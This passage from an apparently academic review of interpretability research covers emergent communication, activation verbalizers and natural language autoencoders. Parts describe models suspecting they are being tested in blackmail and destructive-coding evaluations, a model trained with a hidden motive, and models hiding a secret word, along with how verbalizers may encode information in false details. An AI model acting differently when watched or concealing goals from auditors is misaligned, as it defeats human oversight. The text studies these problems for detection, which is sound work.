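*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) used a naming game to test whether the symbols that two agents use to coordinate stand for something a person would recognise. A Sender network saw two photographs of different kinds of thing, with one marked as the target, and sent one of 100 symbols. A Receiver saw the same photographs in random order and used the symbol to pick the target. Both earned a reward if the Receiver picked correctly. The photographs covered 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets, and the agents received them as vectors from a frozen image classifier.

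The trained agents chose correctly on all new pairs of photographs. When random numbers replaced the image vectors, they were still right 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a harder version, the Receiver had different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. Agents trained this way were right 83% of the time on new photographs and 87% on random numbers.

A rule such as "the target has the higher value on feature 17" would produce this result, because it works as well for noise as for pictures of beavers. The agents' internal states also suggest that they were not sorting pictures by kind. In the easier game, the two agents represented the pictures in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98), but their representations agreed only weakly with the classifier's (0.33). Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the classifier but −0.27 in the Sender, while a cabin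 and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the classifier but 0.94 in the Sender.

Success on noise shows that agents can win the game without concepts such as "beaver", but the symbols may still have carried some information about kinds. In the harder version, the Sender and Receiver had no photograph in common, so their 83% success rate must have come from something that different photographs of beavers share, even if only a texture.

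Later work supports the general point. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) replicated the noise result. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that agents can win such games by turning low-level image content into arbitrary codes, much as software computes a short fingerprint for a file.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, define a code as semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer together than two random inputs. They prove that a code can be optimal without being consistent when the Receiver only has to pick the target from a few candidates. When the Receiver has to rebuild the input from the message, every optimal code is consistent, under mild assumptions. Consistency therefore depends more on what the task demands than on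 how well the agents do it. Even a consistent code may not match human words, because ripe tomatoes and red balls could be close enough as inputs to share a message.

Agents can also succeed at a task while interpreting the same signal differently. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied a game in which one agent observes a red or green state and another, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. They share only the signal and the reward, and either agent can play either role. Over 1,000 runs, pairs of agents always reached the full reward, but on average the receiver responded to a signal as the sender would have only 49% of the time.

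Suppose the correct response to red is to open a switch. Agent A sends "wa" for red, and agent B opens the switch when it receives "wa". B sends "bo" for red, and A opens the switch when it receives "bo". Every round succeeds, but A would close the switch if it received "wa", its own signal for red. A third agent would receive "wa" for red from A and "bo" for red from B. When Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent after training, the average reward settled at only 80% of the maximum. When three agents all interacted from the start, the receiver did what the sender would have done 98% of the time. Adding a new partner is therefore a much better test of whether agents share a word's meaning than running more rounds with the old one.

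### New words over a frozen encoder

Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, tested which words a learner can attach to an encoder's existing states. The learners received images through a frozen DINOv2 encoder and had to learn nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "mimsy". They could look but not act. Each word came with five example pictures, and the learner then chose among three words for a new picture. The simplest learner averaged the vectors of each word's examples and picked the word with the closest average:

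| What the word covered | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One category, such as frogs | 94.3% |
| Two categories close together in the encoder's space | 84.7% |
| Two categories at a middle distance | 65.4% |
| Two distant categories | 53.0% |

Vera describes the last result as approaching chance, but chance is about 33%, so these learners still learned a good deal. The design may also explain part of the decline. If the competing words were also pairs, confusing cats with dogs is harmless when one word covers both, but it is an error when cats share a word with trucks and dogs share one with ships.

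A second experiment avoids this problem by testing each pair against two single categories from other groups. It also separates visual similarity, measured in the encoder's space, from similarity in kind, measured in WordNet. Learners were right 87.7% of the time for pairs that were close in the encoder's space but different in kind, and 82.4% for pairs that were similar in kind but far apart in that space. The difference is small, but distance in the encoder's space clearly predicted success, and distance in WordNet added almost nothing. A word is therefore easier to learn when it groups things the encoder already represents as similar.

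The learner was also worse at matching words to pictures than at naming pictures. When it had to find the picture for a word among ten candidates, with the wrong ones chosen to look similar, it was right only 46.5% of the time, even for single categories. Testing only naming would have overestimated how well it had learned the words.

Several learners given different examples all agreed on 93.3% of pictures without communicating, and on 97.8% when they gave each other feedback. Most of the agreement evidently came from the encoder they shared. If two systems use the same encoder, their agreement on a word is little evidence that the word is right.

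### Putting plans into words, and words into plans

Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's internal state will change after each action. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, a system that describes such a plan before the agent carries it out. It takes 16 predicted states and writes out what the agent will do and what will happen. During training, a narrator, which is a hand-written program with access to the simulator's true state, describes what happened, and Somniloquy learns to produce the same description from the agent's internal states.

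To test a translation, the researchers carried out the plan and compared the translation with the narrator's account of the result. They measured the match with BLEU-4, which scores shared words and short phrases from 0 to 1. Scores stayed high in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, and were lower and less steady in a simulated kitchen.

A mismatch could mean that the translator misread the plan or that the world model made a wrong prediction. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between the two. A match can be misleading too. In Crafter, every episode of a training run took place in the same world, so the translator could have learned the agent's routine and described what usually happens next. Giving it only the first state of each plan would show how accurate such descriptions can be. Another check would be to make the world model predict something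 false, in which case a faithful translation should also be false.

They also used the translator to set goals. The agent practised inside its world model and earned a reward whenever the translation of its imagined states contained the requested goal, such as going to the red key. In the real simulator, it then reached each of the four tested goals every time. This is better evidence of grounding than shared words, since the agent had to reach the actual key. But they trained it in one fixed environment, so if the key never moved, "red key" may have meant only a certain corner to the agent.

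Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025), in *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions*, worked in the opposite direction, from human instructions to an agent's internal concepts. The agent, STAR, divides a space into regions according to which places it can reach from where, and divides it more finely as it learns. A language model received the instructions, a map of the regions, a list of which regions are neighbours, and the start and goal, and had to list the regions the agent should cross. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how much its answer overlapped with experts' answers.

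All four language models scored 1 with the coarsest division of a simple maze. With the finest, which had 23 regions, Grok scored 0.89 and Claude 3.7 only 0.34. In a second task, the agent had to push a block into a pit and cross over it. The model used for the detailed tests did poorly on the route after the push, apparently because it did not account for the fact that the agent could now cross the pit.

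Ma and colleagues also asked 11 people to write directions for each division, and used those directions with the other divisions. Scores were expected to fall but didn't, and some rose. Ma and colleagues concluded that the model relied on "surface-level patterns" and not on the regions. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because directions such as "right, then up, then left" suit any division of the maze. But three people had referred to the regions explicitly, and even with their directions, scores didn't depend on whether the directions matched the division.

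The prompt's map, start and goal may also have been enough to find the route without any directions, which a blind control could check.

### What acting adds

Acting can correct mistakes that captions don't. If the people who caption fruit photographs judge ripeness by colour, their captions will never correct a system that calls all red fruit "ripe". A robot whose reward depends on how the fruit tastes would lose reward whenever it chose a hard red strawberry, even if people called that strawberry ripe. It could also squeeze the fruit before choosing, and so find cases where colour and ripeness don't match.

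This advantage comes from the consequences of the action, not from having a body, which Coelho Mollo and Millière argue isn't needed for reference. Hermann's agent had only part of this advantage. It had to reach the right object, but a program decided which object was right by comparing it with the instruction. The designers' categories therefore determined the reward, much as annotators' categories determine captions. The variety of rooms and objects tested the agent's words more than its movement did, and a set of pictures could vary in the same way.

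An agent's actions can also shape a concept without shaping the word for it. STAR's regions depend on where the robot can go, so they are more plausibly about the maze than a captioned vector would be. But the language models matched directions to those regions using only a written map. Somniloquy's agent also learned by acting, but its vocabulary came from the narrator.

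## Language models trained to describe activations

Somniloquy learned to describe plans from a narrator that had access to the true state of a simulated world. No narrator has that kind of access to a language model's activations, so people who train verbalizers need another source of correct descriptions. The source they choose largely determines what a verbalizer's text is evidence of.

### An activation in place of a word

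A verbalizer receives an activation much as a frozen language model receives an image vector. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder, and the activation replaces the placeholder's embedding. Patchscopes inserts a single activation, while LIT, the training method for LatentQA, inserts the activations from every input position.

Language models don't normally receive middle-layer activations as input, and the magnitude of the inserted vector matters. In their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this vector much longer than a typical embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes almost unchanged through the early layers until it reaches layers that can use it.

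Unlike a lens, a verbalizer can write any sentence, including one about something the activation doesn't contain.

### Reading the text instead of the activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalizers reveal anything about a model that its input doesn't already give away. In their first test, the target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. The control gives the same language model the text and no activations. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question:

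| Method | What the answering model received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations from every position | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Control | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The control matched or beat both methods, even though Patchscopes had several attempts at each question and only one had to be correct. Anyone who reads "United States" can name the dollar without access to another model, so a high score on this test can't show that a verbalizer extracted any information about its target.

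Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations, then gave the reconstructed text to a language model along with the question. This two-step method did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question and eight points worse on the two about athletes. So a verbalizer could score well by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that verbalizers work this way, but the benchmark could not have been used to tell if they did.

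To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people and kept the biographies from the verbalizer. Each biography gave a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the stereotypes for each name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target. After the shuffle, LIT's answers fitted the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so the verbalizer was apparently recognising the name and predicting the attributes from it.

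In a third version, with made-up names and attributes, every method scored zero. This result is less informative than it seems, because the verbalizer would have had to write invented words that it had not been trained on. The activations may also not have contained the answers in a readable form. On a related set of invented people, a linear probe trained on the activations was right only 18–38% of the time when choosing among at most ten possible answers.

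The reverse experiment provides stronger evidence. The verbalizer was trained on the invented people's biographies and the target was not, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. LIT instead gave the attributes from the biographies in 12–45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but they still presented information from the verbalizer as if it came from the target.

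### How a natural language autoencoder works

LIT needs questions with known answers, which researchers usually take from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders instead score a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

Let h be an activation from a middle or late layer of the target, rescaled to length 1. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, receives h at its placeholder, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is another copy with the later layers removed. It receives only z, and a trained linear map turns its last internal vector into an estimate of the activation, R(z). The loss is

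L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the loss from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If always guessing h̄ gave an average squared distance of 0.5 and the reconstructor's was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

Training begins with a warm start, because a fresh copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Claude never receives the activations, so its lists are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the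 witness". This stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely, while the reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while their FVE rose.

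### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions relate to what the target model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, ending in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme.

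They then edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two vectors, and the researchers added the difference Δ to the target's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

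The result is good evidence that the reconstructor uses "rabbit" and "mouse" with roughly their ordinary English meanings. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer correctly described a plan, since adding a mouse direction might produce mentions of mice regardless of what the activation originally contained.

A second edit avoids part of this problem. The system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude answered a request for a random odd number with an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, although the edit hadn't added the word "odd". However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

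### What the text alone doesn't give

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a control like the one Li and colleagues used and got a different result. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its activations than when given the text.

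The information was in the text, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Qwen3-8B's activations evidently carried some of this information, but the model didn't use it in its answers. The warm start might also explain part of the advantage, because it trained the verbalizer on another Claude model's summaries, which may have made it more likely to comment on authors and periods.

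In a cleaner test, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on the original models to twelve of these fine-tuned models, and the descriptions stated the secret word at 14–27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave a verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered the word for most of the models (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

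A verbalizer that never learned the secret can't supply it from memory, though it might guess it from the hints. Bazzani and Mossing's results count against guessing, because the verbalizer mentioned the secret word far more often when describing activations from the very start of the model's reply, before the model had given a hint, than from anywhere later.

They had no such success with questions about causes. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, and tested whether a description revealed that the mark had caused the model's mistake. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite a study in which several methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

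### Checking a claim about suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the verbalizer's text indirectly, because there is no way to directly verify whether Claude believed it was taking a test. They changed factors that should make this belief more or less likely and measured whether mentions of a test changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random positions and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them suggested that the model thought it was being evaluated.

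Anthropic first compared evaluations with ordinary use, and reports signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary Claude conversations. Next, they steered the model with a vector computed from prompts that did or did not say it was being tested. Mentions of testing rose when they steered towards testing and fell when they steered away. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

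All of these results are consistent with the descriptions tracking a belief. The first and third comparisons fit the alternative from Šekrst and Geld equally well, since real conversations and realistic prompts also look less like benchmarks. Steering is better evidence because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the vector may represent only the topic of testing, which a model can represent without believing that it is being tested.

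Omissions from the descriptions are even harder to interpret. In the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing. They did not mention the suspicion even right beside those written statements.

Anthropic also tried the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and under 3% without it. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights may have encoded the motive. An auditor can use that information either way, but the result doesn't show that the verbalizer decoded the motive from the activations.

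### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often the descriptions were wrong about the input. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's descriptions into separate claims and compare them with the text. About 64% of claims about themes matched the text, versus 28% of claims about named things and 24% of claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a source that was not in the passage.

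Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes in the descriptions and give little weight to details that appear only once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as reconstruction improved.

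*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a worse pattern in three smaller open models, where unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The paper also examined descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, and the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in them. Yet a judge given only a description picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

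The 76–93% figure probably overstates the errors in describing the activation, because a verbalizer often writes what the target model predicts will come next. Such a claim may be true of the activation even if the text so far doesn't support it.

### A start from false descriptions

A 2026 experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. The experimenters warm-started one autoencoder on Claude's usual descriptions and another on descriptions in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The experimenters then trained both autoencoders for reconstruction and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new passages.

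| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Final plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the passage, since nobody knows what would be true of the activation. After training, the two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Training for reconstruction barely corrected the false start, and it made the ordinary descriptions less plausible.

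It did remove useless text. In another run, Claude's descriptions all ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and takes up space in a description of limited length. A false claim that changes with the passage can still help the reconstructor.

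### How false words can carry true information

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "ship" wherever it should write "cat", and "cat" wherever it should write "ship". If the reconstructor learned the same swap, every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before. More generally, for any reversible change of wording s, a reconstructor R′ with

R′(s(z)) = R(z)

gives the same loss. As with the agents in the naming game, nothing in the task makes their messages match English.

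For Šekrst and Geld, the problem is that identifying an activation differs from describing it. A false sentence can identify an activation, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its story.

A complete swap of "cat" and "ship" is unlikely in practice, because the reconstructor starts as a language model that has already learned both words, and the mouse experiment suggests that some words keep their ordinary meanings. A partial code is more realistic. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a passage gives a musician's real surname as Grizzell, and the description contains "Gellell" and "Ellzell" instead. Both are wrong, but they preserve part of the spelling, which could help the reconstructor.

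A July 2026 post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, measured which words the reconstructor relies on. About 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. The reconstructor evidently relied heavily on the false details.

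Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so a code based on exact wording or order is unlikely. But translation preserves false details, such as a wrong name, so the test would not detect a code made of them.

The experiment with false descriptions doesn't prove that its autoencoder used such a code. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else, and that word seems to matter a great deal. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which covers the end of the passage, still reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the reconstruction may have depended on a few true words.

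The experiment also used a small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in the standard set-up. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produces far more true claims, but its FVE is only 0.61, which is one more reason not to use reconstruction as a measure of truth.

### Rewards for true claims

An obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for getting facts right. The July post describes adding a score for the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, the score rose from 0.124 to 0.417 while FVE stayed at about 0.42, so the false details had not been necessary for that level of reconstruction. However, the test covered only one model, and exact matching rewards a verbalizer for copying names whether or not they matter to the activation.

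Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer based on a language model's judgments of whether its claims were true or false. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, a description that had wrongly named specific universities became "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. However, the verbalizer also became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

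Both rewards compare the description with the text, so they would penalize a description that is true of the concept but not of the scene, such as "sheep" for the woolly dog.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that the usual loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four. The best single guess is therefore no better than before, and the description doesn't reduce the loss.

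The Flow-NLA method also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the description "east or west" is now enough for the reconstructor to identify east. In three models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the usual ones. The share of unsupported claims was 9–17 percentage points lower, but still 61–73%.

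*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes changing the target model so that its activations are easier to decode. It evaluates each claim in a description separately, by whether the claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, which is a better standard than one reconstruction score for the whole description. However, a researcher who used this method to audit an existing model would be studying an altered version of it.

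### Small adapters trained on labelled vectors

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, keep the language model frozen and train only a small adapter that prepares the vector for insertion. Its simplest useful form is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is one number and b is a vector. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, that makes 4,097 trained values. The training pairs are vectors that already have labels. Some are directions from sparse autoencoders with automatically written labels, and others come from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the title of a Wikipedia article.

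On new Wikipedia topics, the best adapter, a full matrix, picked out the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 1% without training. For the sparse autoencoder's directions, Pepper and colleagues had a language model write texts that fitted a label, then checked whether those texts activated the direction. Labels from the best adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the original training labels. There were six different adapter labels to choose from, so a fairer comparison is with the original label plus five paraphrases, which reached 60%.

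An adapter can produce better labels than the ones it was trained on because it learns from thousands of them, and their individual errors partly cancel out. In one hand-picked case, the model without training described a direction as "a small hill or mound of earth". The original label was about completing a code snippet, and texts written to fit it activated the direction 2% of the time. The adapter's label was about event listeners and callback functions, and texts written to fit that label activated the direction every time.

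This test is stricter than judging whether a label seems right, because a wrong label usually fails to activate the direction. It can still miss a surface correlation, since texts about ripe strawberries would probably activate a direction for redness.

The vector b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in training loss. Since b is the same for every activation, it can't contain information about any particular one. It seems to supply the format and a default kind of answer, while αh supplies the content. Training loss is therefore a poor measure of how well an adapter reads activations. A full matrix, with 16.8 million values, did worse than smaller adapters on the sparse autoencoder's directions because it partly memorized the training pairs, which is also a risk with a large interface layer.

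Pepper and colleagues also looked for unstated steps in reasoning. Llama 3.1 completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. Across 500 such prompts, descriptions named the unstated step in 91% of cases with the adapter and 56% without it. A prompt counted as a success if the name appeared in a description from any layer and position. Even among the prompts where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. The model that writes the descriptions can also link *The Republic* to Plato, so it may have received only the book's title and supplied the name itself. This is the problem that Li and colleagues found with invented people.

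### Giving a concept a new word

All these methods describe activations in existing words, but some concepts may not have a word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a new word to a frozen model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. The training data might contain a question followed by "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, and then a one-sentence answer. The model learns to associate the word with whatever the answers have in common.

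They then ask the model what the word means. To test the definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measure how far the model's behaviour moves towards the training examples:

(score with the definition − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score)

A result of 100% means that the definition changes behaviour as much as the examples would suggest. The researchers tested seven behaviours with Gemma 3, a model with four billion parameters:

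| Behaviour in the examples | New word | Long definition | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long definitions worked almost as well as the new words, but Gemma had help writing them from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the answers into a definition. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini could also pick up on how the answers were written, such as how often they used "like".

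Some definitions work on models but make little sense to people, so a reader judging them by plausibility would reject them. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the examples. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The synonym also shortened Gemini's answers.

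The seven behaviours all have ordinary English descriptions, so they don't test concepts that lack a word. Hewitt and colleagues came closer when they used a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put examples in the prompt instead. But the experiment measured how often the word produced those answers, not whether Gemma could define it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short account of the same research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows when models can describe what a new word has taught them.

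The new word can also take on more meaning than its trainers intended. It makes Gemma answer in a clipped tone, which Gemma doesn't do when explicitly asked for a single-sentence answer. The examples were terse as well as short, and the word seems to have come to mean both.

The definition for wrong answers has a similar problem. It instructs the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, and contains nothing about being wrong. Nonsense is rarely correct, so the definition scored 127%. To find out whether it captures wrongness itself, a researcher would have to check whether it also leads the model to give fluent, sensible answers that are false.

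## What human ratings of description accuracy measure

Hewitt and colleagues could test a definition by putting it into a prompt and measuring what the model did. Most descriptions get a simpler test, in which people read them and decide whether they are accurate. Moayeri and colleagues, for example, reported 92% acceptance. Whether such a percentage measures how well a method reads a network depends on what the raters could see, and often they saw nothing from inside the network.

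### What the raters see

In the simplest design, a rater sees a picture and a caption and judges how well they match. This is a fair test of a system that describes pictures, but it doesn't involve the network's internal state. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) makes the same objection to automatic scores that compare image and text with CLIP. These scores mainly reward a description for mentioning visible things, whether or not those things influenced the network. Another method covers the part of the picture that the description mentions and checks whether the network's prediction changes. This does involve the network, but it can't distinguish "snake body" from "scaly texture", because both refer to nearly the same pixels.

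In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), two graduate students rated descriptions of 200 video samples by comparing them with reference captions, without access to the videos. A description could therefore lose marks for mentioning something real that the reference left out.

When raters judge a description of a unit, they usually see it next to the inputs that activate the unit most. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, lists this as the most common use of human evaluation. The network contributes to the rating because its activations selected the examples. A high score shows that the description fits the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, but the raters don't see inputs that activate it weakly or not at all.

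In a more demanding design, the rater, usually a language model, reads a description and predicts how strongly the unit will respond to a new input. The researcher then compares the predictions with the real activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how Anthropic used the correlation between the two as a feature's interpretability score. In principle this design supports the strongest conclusion, because a description scores lower both when the unit fires unexpectedly and when it unexpectedly fails to fire, but the strength of the conclusion in practice depends on which inputs the researcher chooses.

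### A unit that is 90% "dog"

Suppose a unit fires on 200 of 10,000 images, and 180 of those 200 contain a dog. Raters who look through the 200 images will call the label "dog" 90% accurate. But 1,000 of the 10,000 images contain dogs:

| | Dog in the image | No dog |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 180 | 20 |
| Unit silent | 820 | 8,980 |

The unit responds to only 18% of the dog images. It misses the other 820, so a lack of response doesn't mean that an image has no dog. The unit may respond to something narrower, such as one breed or close-ups of dogs' faces.

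Researchers who treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity call the 90% "recall" and the 18% "precision", while those who treat the unit as a dog detector swap the names.

Overall accuracy doesn't help, because the unit is inactive on most images. The label "dog" matches the unit's activity on 9,160 images, or 91.6%. If none of the images showed a unicorn, the label "unicorn" would score higher, at 98%, because it would match on all 9,800 images where the unit is inactive.

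Rating only the active images also favours vague labels. If 196 of the 200 images contain an animal, "animal" scores 98% and beats "dog", and "object" would probably score 100%.

The 18% depends on what counts as firing. If the researcher defined firing as the top 2% of activations, the unit could fire on only 200 images, so no label that covers 1,000 images could score above 20%. The full range of activations would show whether the unit responds to the other dogs only a little less strongly.

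The dogs it misses may also follow a pattern. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a sparse autoencoder feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, and another feature activates for those instead. If a second unit activated for poodles in place of the first, the first unit's top images would contain no poodles. Raters would have no reason to notice, since 180 pictures of other dogs look like good evidence for "dog".

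### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning, so a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

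A description of an internal state is faithful if it is true of that state. Suppose two encoders process the earlier photograph of the white, woolly dog. One produces its usual vector for dogs and the other its usual vector for sheep, but both systems write "a dog on grass". The word "dog" is true of the first encoder's state and false of the second's. A rater who sees only the photograph and the sentence sees the same thing in both cases, so the ratings can't reflect the difference, even with more raters or more careful ones.

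Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's judgements of how good an explanation is. People who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also conclude that such tests should not rely on correct answers supplied by people, because an explanation should also work when the model is wrong.

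They are also wary of tests that measure whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

This argument applies only to people's opinions about whether a description fits the model. It doesn't apply if people just say whether each picture contains a dog, and a researcher compares their answers with the unit's activations. The answers show what people mean by "dog", and the activations come from the network, so nobody has to guess what is inside it. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention a related test, in which people try to predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation.

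They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation always simplifies and will fail somewhere. The label "dog" is fairly faithful to the unit's strongest responses but a poor guide to when the unit doesn't respond.

### Fifteen images per unit

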